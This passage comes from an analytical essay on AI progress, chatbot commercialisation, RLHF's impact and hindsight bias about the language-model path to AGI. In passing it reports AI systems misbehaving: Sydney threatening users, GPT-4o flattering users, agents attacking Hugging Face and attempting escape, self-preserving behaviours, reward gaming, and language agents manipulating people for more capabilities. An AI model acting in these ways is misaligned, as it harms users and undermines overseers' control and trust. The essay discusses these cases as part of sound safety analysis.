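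Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The acceleration is therefore probable, but its size is uncertain.

The most important point about warning is that the evidence of accelerating progress depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Results from unreleased models make that hard to believe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, so readers have to take much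 of the assessment on trust. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair concern, but it means that a company can have good safety reasons for withholding such evidence from the public.

Outside evaluators working at the companies would partly solve this problem. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the White House's September accord with leading AI companies recommends similar steps. Fewer people get a warning from evaluators than from a public chatbot, but the warning can come earlier.

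### Forecasters and ordinary users

Experts with access to the same public evidence have mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Yudkowsky's essay describes an early sign that their forecasts were not well thought out. In the 2016 survey by Grace and her colleagues, researchers gave an even chance that every occupation could be automated within 121 years. Others, asked the nearly equivalent question of when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, said 44 years. One of the essay's readers suggested a partial excuse, since the first group had just estimated when a series of harder and harder jobs could be automated and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" last.

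In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and the survey's definition of it is demanding. Elsewhere, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. People who follow AI closely have also underestimated it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find much acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

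These errors delay the response even when the evidence is public. A government that plans for AGI to arrive around 2050 has no reason to rush a law through in 2026. The errors also confirm Yudkowsky's main prediction, since after four years of chatbots experts still don't agree that AGI is close.

Another drawback of gradual progress is that people get used to it. A program that could hold a conversation would have astonished almost anyone in 2018, but within a few years of ChatGPT's release such programs were an ordinary feature of office software. When change comes in small steps, people have many chances to notice it but rarely a reason to react to one step rather than wait for the next.

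Even people who work on a danger can know about it for years without taking it seriously. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who had been involved in AI safety for some time but laughed at the idea that an AI would decide to escape during a test. That summer's incidents changed that. One person's account proves little, but it fits the record of 2026, when a visible failure led companies to show more restraint in four months than better chatbots had in three years.

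### Would game-playing agents have warned fewer people?

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in 2016 is the closest available comparison. DeepMind says that more than 200 million people watched it. Governments responded mainly by trying to catch up. South Korea announced a large programme of AI investment within days of the match, and in 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither was a response to the risk of losing control of AI, and the match led no country to pass a law about that risk.

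People could easily admire the AlphaGo match without feeling threatened. They couldn't use AlphaGo or test what else it could do, and a sceptic could say that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought. Yudkowsky himself saw the match only as a possible warning sign. He thought it showed that existing methods were more general than he had expected, but admitted that nobody knew whether such a victory meant that AGI was ten years away. By contrast, people who ask a chatbot for legal advice and then for a poem can see its generality for themselves.

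Christiano's argument also applies less well to these agents. He expected weaker versions of AGI to change the world because they would be useful, but an agent that has mastered 40 video games is hardly more useful to an office than one that has mastered 20. Its developers could have made much progress towards general intelligence with few customers and only occasional headlines. By the time the agent could do valuable work, it might have been close to dangerous, and governments would have had to start preparing from scratch.

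Reinforcement-learning agents might also have given useful warning. One that beat generals at realistic war games might have frightened governments much sooner than a polite assistant did. DeepMind published its main results, so researchers would have known roughly how far it had got. But experts would have had to persuade everyone else to worry about a machine that hardly anyone had used, and they had been trying to raise concern about AI, with little success, since before AlphaGo.

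## Did the commercial appeal of chatbots use up the time gained?

People who tried ChatGPT could see how general it was and find uses for it, and many were willing to pay. Language models had given safety researchers a period in which AI could discuss human values but do little harm. The money that chatbots attracted may have shortened that period.

A model that follows instructions can help a lawyer, a programmer and a student without separate training for each. Its sales, and the prospect of more, pay for a larger model that can do more jobs. The revenue attracts rivals, and every company then has a reason to release its next model first. DeepMind's Go-playing program had no such market, and in 2018 the company lost £470 million on revenue of about £103 million, most of which came from its parent company, Alphabet.

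### From ChatGPT to the spending of 2026

Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, which was faster growth than any earlier consumer app had achieved. The New York Times had reported the previous December that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. In January Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, announced a new investment that the press reported as $10 billion. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft presented one for its search engine, Bing, the next day. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

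Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all started in 2023. The appeal of chatbots doesn't explain every new competitor, since the hedge fund behind DeepSeek was buying AI chips before ChatGPT came out.

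The table shows the spending and revenue that followed. The spending figures come from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the asset manager Vanguard covering the companies with the largest data centres. The revenue figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*.

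| Year | Capital spending by the largest data-centre companies | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | – |
| 2021 | $131 billion | – |
| 2022 | $159 billion | – |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $41 million |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $386 million |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion (partly forecast) | $16.3 billion (first half) |

American rules require auditors to check the annual figures in a prospectus but not the half-year ones. OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Axios reported in September 2026 that it was running at nearly $70 billion a year, but the figure is unaudited and came from unnamed sources.

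Customers now pay for a large part of the computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 55% of its revenue. Its operating loss was $693 million. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in its own valuation.

Investors' hopes matter as much as sales. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing, about 25 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. To meet that commitment, it has to keep growing. Mowshowitz also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down alone. Yet a month later Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks without waiting for an agreement, so commercial pressure hasn't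 prevented all restraint.

### Did safety research help to start the race?

Paul Christiano developed RLHF at OpenAI as safety research, and the company used it in training ChatGPT. Some people therefore blamed safety researchers for the race. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) answered that RLHF was not very important to sales. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway when they needed it.

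In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

His main critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly by setting Google and Microsoft against each other, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. He doubted that others would soon have done the same work, arguing that among the leading companies only OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, had set up their own RLHF training. DeepMind had described a chatbot trained with RLHF, Sparrow, two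 months before ChatGPT. But Sparrow's team included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, so Sparrow is weak evidence that anyone would have developed the method independently.

Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had sold a model trained to imitate its own best-rated answers, and that the RLHF version that replaced it was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to talk to and open to anyone, and because the public had missed two years of progress. He thought people would have caught up eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

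The discussion soon turned to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which insulted and threatened some of its users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that a company needs RLHF to turn a language model into a product it can sell. One commenter blamed poor training rather than missing RLHF, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Another suggestion, which its writer called a "pretty uninformed" guess, was that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to produce good ones, which matters to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot.

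Habryka and Christiano were closer on the numbers than their tone suggests. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023, very broadly defined, was between $200 billion and $500 billion. An extra $10 billion is 2–5% of that, and Christiano agreed it was plausible. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment and might have had a large effect on the race.

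Christiano had also objected that if every important event in AI got credit for $10 billion of investment, the total would far exceed the amount by which investment could vary. He later withdrew part of this objection. When events are independent, their variances add up, so their typical combined effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects. If a hundred events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the total variance is 100 × 10² = 10,000, and the typical swing is the square root of that, or $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion. ChatGPT could therefore have mattered as much as Habryka said and still left enough of the variation for other events to explain.

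He thought the strongest argument against people like himself was instead that researchers motivated by safety had helped to train large language models. This seems right, because although RLHF made GPT-3 easier to sell, the product depended on training the model first.

### What changed after ChatGPT

If chatbots sped up AI progress, the effect should be visible in the computing power used to train the largest models. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, found no clear change in the growth rate. The computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 and about 4.4-fold a year after February 2022. The second figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8, so the analysis could have missed a fairly large change.

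As a check, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and assumed fourfold growth a year. This predicts about 1 × 10²⁵ training calculations for the largest model of March 2023, and GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. For the largest model of that December it predicts 4 × 10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 can't show ChatGPT's influence, because OpenAI had finished training it by August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Gemini Ultra is a better test, and it is close to the old trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth for language models at fivefold a year since 2020.

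But chatbots may have made a difference even though the trend was steady, because staying on it costs more each year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Another four years at that rate would multiply the cost by 33. Google could have paid for a while from its advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic needed customers, or investors who expected customers. Without that money, growth would probably have slowed.

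How much time this cost depends on how far growth would have slowed. Suppose computing power grows by a factor of g a year with chatbots and would have grown by a smaller factor, h, without them. After T years, the world without chatbots is behind by

T × (log g / log h − 1) years.

The table uses g = 5 and four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT.

| Yearly growth without chatbots | Time lost after four years |
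|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 3 months |
| 4-fold | 8 months |
| 3-fold | 22 months |

These growth rates are invented, and computing power is only one source of progress. But the table helps explain why estimates of a few weeks can seem too small. Christiano and Habryka were estimating the effect of releasing one product in November 2022. If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, another company would soon have discovered the same market. The table compares the real world with one in which nobody could sell a language model at all, and that difference could be a year or two.

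Spending changed more than training did. By Vanguard's figures, spending grew about 28% a year from 2020 to 2022 and about 72% a year from 2023 to 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* calculates nearly the same recent rate, 70%, from company filings. If the earlier rate had continued, spending in 2026 would be about $430 billion instead of $777 billion. This comparison is crude because the earlier rate comes from two years in the middle of a pandemic. Total spending fell slightly in 2023, before the rapid growth began, but companies changed what they bought that year. Epoch AI reports that new AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

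Spending could accelerate while training stayed on trend because many of the new chips answer customers' requests instead of training models.

Forecasts of AGI also moved closer, though this is harder to interpret. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median date for AGI was about 2040 in late 2022, according to Max Roser of Our World in Data. By March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was about ten years away. But Roser notes that the median had already moved about a decade closer in the spring of 2022, when several impressive models appeared before ChatGPT's release. In July 2026 the median was October 2032, almost the same as in early 2023, although companies had since spent far more than anyone was planning to when ChatGPT came out. The forecasters were mostly learning what AI could already do, so the shift in early 2023 doesn't measure how much the money sped up progress.

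### Would slower spending have stored up a jump?

Christiano also didn't worry much about the speed-up because he thought holding back would make later progress more abrupt. If researchers avoid making AI more useful, he argued, people will underestimate it for longer, and companies will later increase their spending faster from a lower starting point. Chips also keep getting cheaper while companies wait, which would add to the jump. He would rather the training runs for AI that transforms the world cost $10 billion than $1 billion. He also expects most useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, which makes extra years with weak systems less valuable.

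Epoch AI's current figures allow a rough estimate of the possible jump. Training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.49-fold. If developers trained no larger models for three years, cheaper chips would give them about 3.3 times (1.49³) as much computing power for the same money. Raising their budgets to the level they would otherwise have reached would multiply that by about 43 (3.5³). The next model could then use about 140 times as much computing power as the last, with no intermediate models for researchers to study.

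However, the factor of 43 assumes that the chips exist. Manufacturers don't make 43 times as many AI chips without evidence of demand, and the sixfold growth of 2023 came after ChatGPT had provided that evidence. A data centre that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Only the factor of 3.3 is stored up, and part of it depends on the income that chip makers earn from AI.

More hardware can sit unused when experiments are small. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that researchers could scale up quickly from 2010 to 2018 because ordinary computers had far more capacity than anyone used for AI. Growth slowed once training runs reached around 10²² calculations, perhaps because larger runs needed purpose-built clusters. By 2022 the largest runs were well past that point, so there was less room for a jump when Christiano wrote than there would have been a decade earlier.

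There is some spare hardware now. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Once they use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as production does, and spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The boom may therefore have brought progress forward, with a slower period to follow.

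### What paying customers did for safety

Customers want a model that does what they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to work on one part of alignment. People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was much worse at following instructions. Public use also quickly exposes a model to more odd situations than its developers could think of themselves. Newspapers reported threats made by Microsoft's chatbot Sydney within days of its release, and Microsoft quickly limited the length of its conversations.

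But customers reward the behavior they can see. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. The company traced the problem partly to training on users' thumbs-up ratings. Companies also have little commercial reason to fix a model they don't sell. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

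The effect on regulation is disputed too. Habryka expected laws to be harder to pass once Google and Microsoft were both racing. In the discussion of Christiano's post, another reader replied that big companies often welcome rules that cost their smaller competitors more, and that a series of startling products might make voters want regulation. The prediction about voters has held up fairly well, since the public noticed ChatGPT at once and the first binding laws followed within three years.

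Selling shares has also forced some disclosure. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its models could show "self-preserving behaviors" and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, thinks it still plays down the danger and mentions the risk to human survival only briefly.

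### Good technology in bad circumstances

In the 2026 LessWrong discussion of *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment*, the commenter who called humanity "equally unlucky" meant the breakneck pace and the preference for new abilities over safety. Another reader wasn't sure this was true. He suggested that people on the site would have been pleased, years ago, to hear that the two leading companies both knew about the alignment problem and were trying to solve it. He agreed that the profit motive was stronger than expected, but said this was only because AI had improved slowly enough for companies to turn it into products. He thought that slowness improved our chances.

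He has a point, because an AI that went from useless to dangerous in a month would never have had customers. But slow progress attracts money, which then speeds it up. Language models are also easy to sell for much the same reason that they are easy to instruct, so we probably could never have had obedient chatbots without a race.

The reinforcement-learning agents people once expected would have had few customers at first, so a commercial race might not have started for years. But it would then have begun with systems far more capable than the chatbots of 2022, and companies would have had no experience controlling a weaker product.

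About six years passed between GPT-3 and the summer of 2026, when it became clear that language models could do serious harm on their own. Even if chatbots shortened that period by 22 months, the largest loss in the table, safety researchers still had most of the time they would have had otherwise. But the lost months would have come at the end, when models were most like the dangerous ones and researchers could learn the most from experiments.

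## Is the claim of luck a product of hindsight?

People who say we got lucky with language models know how things have gone so far, but how lucky the outcome was depends on what a well-informed person could have expected in 2017. If language models were always likely to come first, their advantages are still good news, but getting them took little luck.

### How to measure luck

Luck can be measured as a difference in risk. Take the risk of catastrophe that a well-informed person should have expected in 2017, averaged over the paths to AGI that were possible then, and subtract the risk on the path the world took:

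luck = (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃) − r₁.

Path 1 is language models first, path 2 is RL agents first, and path 3 is anything else. Each p is the probability of a path as of 2017, and each r is the risk of catastrophe on that path. Suppose the three risks are 10%, 30% and 20%. These risks and the probabilities in the table are invented.

| How foreseeable language models were | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Expected risk | Luck |
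|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surprise | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 23% | 13 points |
| An even chance | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| Nearly certain | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 13% | 3 points |

The actual risk is 10% in every row. Only the expectation changes, which makes the luck more than four times as large in the first row as in the last.

The formula can also be written as

luck = (1 − p₁) × (r̄ − r₁),

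where r̄ is the average risk on the other two paths, weighted by their probabilities. In the first row this is 0.8 × (26.25% − 10%), which is again 13 points. The luck disappears if either factor is zero. Someone who thinks that training on text was the only practical route to AGI makes the first factor nearly zero, and someone who thinks that RL agents would have been just as manageable does the same to the second.

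To judge whether we got lucky, we have to use the probability each path had in 2017, but today's best estimates of how dangerous each one was. A person in 2017 might have thought language models were as dangerous as any other kind of AI. Learning that they are safer changes our estimate of that path's risk, but it doesn't show that the world nearly took a different path.

It may also have been impossible, though nobody knew it, for game-playing agents to become general before language models did. In that case, we were like a gambler who bets on heads and wins, then finds that the coin has heads on both sides. The gambler could not have lost but had no way of knowing that. The gambler was lucky by the definition used here, but not by a stricter one based on what could really have happened. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about AI and still disagree about whether we got lucky.

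The third path is also easy to forget. One reader of *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* suggested that the alternative to neural networks could have been simulated human or animal brains, taught to play, talk and read books. The reader asked how plausible it was that such minds would learn human values but not learn to care about people less intelligent than themselves. Another reader replied that people evolved to care about the weak, but a superintelligence wouldn't naturally come to do so unless its developers gave it a reason to. r₃ could be much higher or lower depending on which reader is right.

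The middle row of the table seems fairer than the first. The first row is closest to what DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have believed in 2017, but the definition depends on what the evidence justified. By the end of that year, there was already good evidence that language models would keep improving with more data, while RL agents still depended on simulators and clear scores. The last row would require confidence in text prediction that hardly anyone expressed in writing before GPT-2.

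### Fischhoff's experiments

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. The classic experiments are in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper.

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the start of the 1814 war between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence stating how the war ended. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them were told a false one. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

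Students who didn't know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. A false report that the Gurkhas had won had a similar effect, raising the average estimate of their chance from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events, and in all 24 comparisons students rated an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

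In a second experiment, students read an outcome and then had to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated it 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know. In a third, students who had read an outcome guessed how others who hadn't would answer, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Telling students to ignore the outcome hardly helped, and they were no better at imagining someone else's ignorance than their own.

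Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's paper have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a web page that tracks them, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect, averaging 0.6 standard deviations. The page records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures. Psychologists have found hindsight bias in hundreds of other studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, so the bias is probably real, but the exact figures from 1975 deserve less trust.

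### Two opposite errors

Hindsight bias makes language models look inevitable. Fischhoff calculated that telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Suppose a fair estimate in 2017 would have given language models a 20% chance of coming first, or odds of 1 to 4. Doubling those odds gives 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. The luck in the first row of the table then falls from 13 points to about 11. The largest effect in his experiments multiplied the odds by 3.5, which would reduce the luck to about 9 points.

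A bias of that size can't explain the whole gap between the first row and the last. Going from a 20% to an 80% chance multiplies the odds by 16. Someone who thinks language models were nearly certain to come first probably has arguments that deserve an answer, as well as a bias. But Fischhoff's students had spent at most half an hour on an unfamiliar event, and people who have used language models every day for years may find it much harder to imagine a world without them.

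People can also misremember their own predictions. In early 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various results of the trips were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards the same people tried to remember their answers. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower ones to things they believed hadn't. So a researcher who sincerely remembers expecting language models to win may be wrong. Memories of surprise are better evidence because they go against this bias. Jan Leike's admission that he had expected agents trained in something like Universe is therefore better evidence than most people's recollection that they saw GPT-3 coming.

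Hindsight can also make the abandoned path look worse than anyone showed it to be. Fischhoff didn't test this directly, because his students judged how likely an outcome had been, not how bad it would have been. But he also asked them how relevant each fact in the passage was to the result, and they gave more weight to facts that fit the ending they had in mind. For example, students who thought the British had won gave a rating of 5.8 out of 7 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. The average was 4.3 for students who didn't know the result and 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

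The boat-racing agent that circled in a lagoon now looks like a warning of a catastrophe we escaped. In 2016 it was a flaw in the reward for one video game, and OpenAI's post about it suggested remedies. If DeepMind had built a safe general agent in 2024, people would probably remember the boat as a minor early fault, and cite early chatbots' threats against their users as proof that language models would have been dangerous.

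The comparison is also unfair to the agents because language models have had years of expensive work on their behaviour, while most developers gave up on general agents without text before doing anything similar for them. The little work they did was promising. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about an hour of a person's time, although nobody knew how to write a reward for one. If another decade of such research would have cut the agents' risk from 30% to 20%, the luck in the first row falls from 13 points to 8.

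Seeing language models as inevitable makes us seem less lucky than we were, and exaggerating the danger of the alternative makes us seem luckier. Because these errors have opposite effects, hindsight is a good reason to distrust any confident estimate of our luck, but not to think we were less lucky than people say.

### A gamble that hasn't ended

People also tend to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was a matter of chance. A driver who gets home safely after drinking may conclude that the risk was small. With language models, there is no result yet to judge by. People still face the 10% risk in the example, so the luck is only in having better odds.

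Those odds cover the whole path, including whatever comes after today's language models. If heavy reinforcement learning removes much of what made the models safe, or if a company follows them with the agent that people originally feared, r₁ was higher than it seemed in 2023. Raising it from 10% to 20% reduces the luck to 5 points in the first row and 1 point in the last. The world would still be better prepared for a dangerous agent that arrived second, but that helps less than avoiding the agent altogether.

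Even the final outcome would be weak evidence about whether we got lucky, because it is a single result. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe with language models at 10%, and another puts it at 30%, the same as with RL agents. The first gives a safe outcome a 90% chance, and the second gives it 70%. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely should, after a safe outcome, give the first a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. After a catastrophe, the figure would be 25%.

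Forgetting how uncertain the past was can make people overconfident about the future. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on Fischhoff's paper, warns that people who see a past without surprises may be heading for a future full of them. Language models were not the obvious route to AGI in 2016, when some of the best-informed people in the world were building game environments. Somebody who believes they were always the obvious route is likely to feel just as sure about what comes next.

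### How much did people choose?

RLHF is the strongest case for crediting people instead of luck, because safety was a stated motive from the start. Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train agents for tasks such as scrambling an egg, where it isn't clear how to write a suitable reward. They connected this difficulty to the worries of Bostrom, Russell and others about AI with the wrong objectives. The resulting method needed feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

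Christiano and colleagues list a long line of earlier work on learning from people's ratings and rankings, and they follow the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make that approach work with large neural networks and much harder tasks. This suggests that somebody else would eventually have done the same, though perhaps years later.

They also started working on language models earlier than the published record suggests. By Christiano's account, he and Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2, built a prototype of RLHF for language models in mid-2017, using older recurrent networks, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about that time, convinced that language models were the most important place to study alignment, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on them.

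That team's first results were the 2019 experiments with GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues explained that people often express complicated information about values in ordinary language, and called learning rewards for language "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". They added that an agent may need to explain itself to the people judging it, to help them judge it more accurately. With only 5,000 human comparisons, they trained GPT-2 to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style, and people preferred the results to the original model's 86% of the time. Safety researchers therefore chose language deliberately, for reasons that still look good, but they were deciding where to apply their method, not what kind of AI the industry would build.

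Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, came closer to arguing for an order of events. The six researchers, all at DeepMind and by then including Irving, divided AI systems into "delegate agents", which act in the world on a person's behalf, and "language agents", which can only produce text. Most earlier work on alignment had assumed delegate agents. The researchers thought it made sense to focus on aligning language agents first, because a system that can only write has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings and may be able to explain itself in terms people understand. Language agents also seemed likely to arrive sooner.

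Kenton and colleagues qualified both safety advantages. They warned that a sufficiently intelligent language agent might manipulate people into giving it other ways to act, and that it would need some incentive to explain itself truthfully. They also noted that someone could connect a language agent's output to machinery, and developers have since connected language models to all kinds of computers. But Kenton and colleagues were recommending where to focus safety research, and did not ask companies to build language agents before other AI. Their paper appeared the year after GPT-3, so it can't have influenced the choice to pursue language models first.

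Pretraining has a different history. One participant in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* points out that Radford developed generative pretraining at OpenAI "with no relationship to alignment". Companies then scaled it up because it worked, so its benefits for safety were an accident.

It is harder to say how much of the later work would have happened without people who cared about safety. In the same discussion, Christiano argues that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning. Habryka answers that Schulman was concerned about safety too, so his team's choices are poor evidence of what an indifferent company would have done. Christiano argues more convincingly that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner. By that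 standard, the safety researchers deserve credit for having RLHF ready when language models became useful, even if somebody else would have developed it later.

Accident and choice also reinforced each other. RLHF began as a method for game-playing agents, so it would have been available on that path too, but it probably does more for a language model, which has already learned what most instructions mean. Another set of invented figures shows how this affects the division of credit between accident and choice. The risks with RLHF are the same as in the earlier example.

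| First general AI | Risk without RLHF | Risk with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| RL agent | 35% | 30% |
| Language model | 20% | 10% |

The full improvement, from an RL agent without RLHF to a language model with it, is 25 points. Getting language models first adds 15 points even without RLHF, and RLHF adds 5 even if agents come first. The other 5 require both, because RLHF works better on a system that already understands people. If we split those 5 equally, 17.5 points are due to accident (language models came first) and 7.5 to choice (people developed RLHF).

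Someone who thinks RLHF mostly teaches models to look good would give choice less credit than this, and someone who thinks an unaligned base model would have been about as dangerous as an RL agent would give it more. But the figures would have to be quite different for choice to be the larger part. Safety researchers made good use of language models, and some of them saw early that language was the right place to work. But other people made the decision that gave them language models to work on, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with safety.
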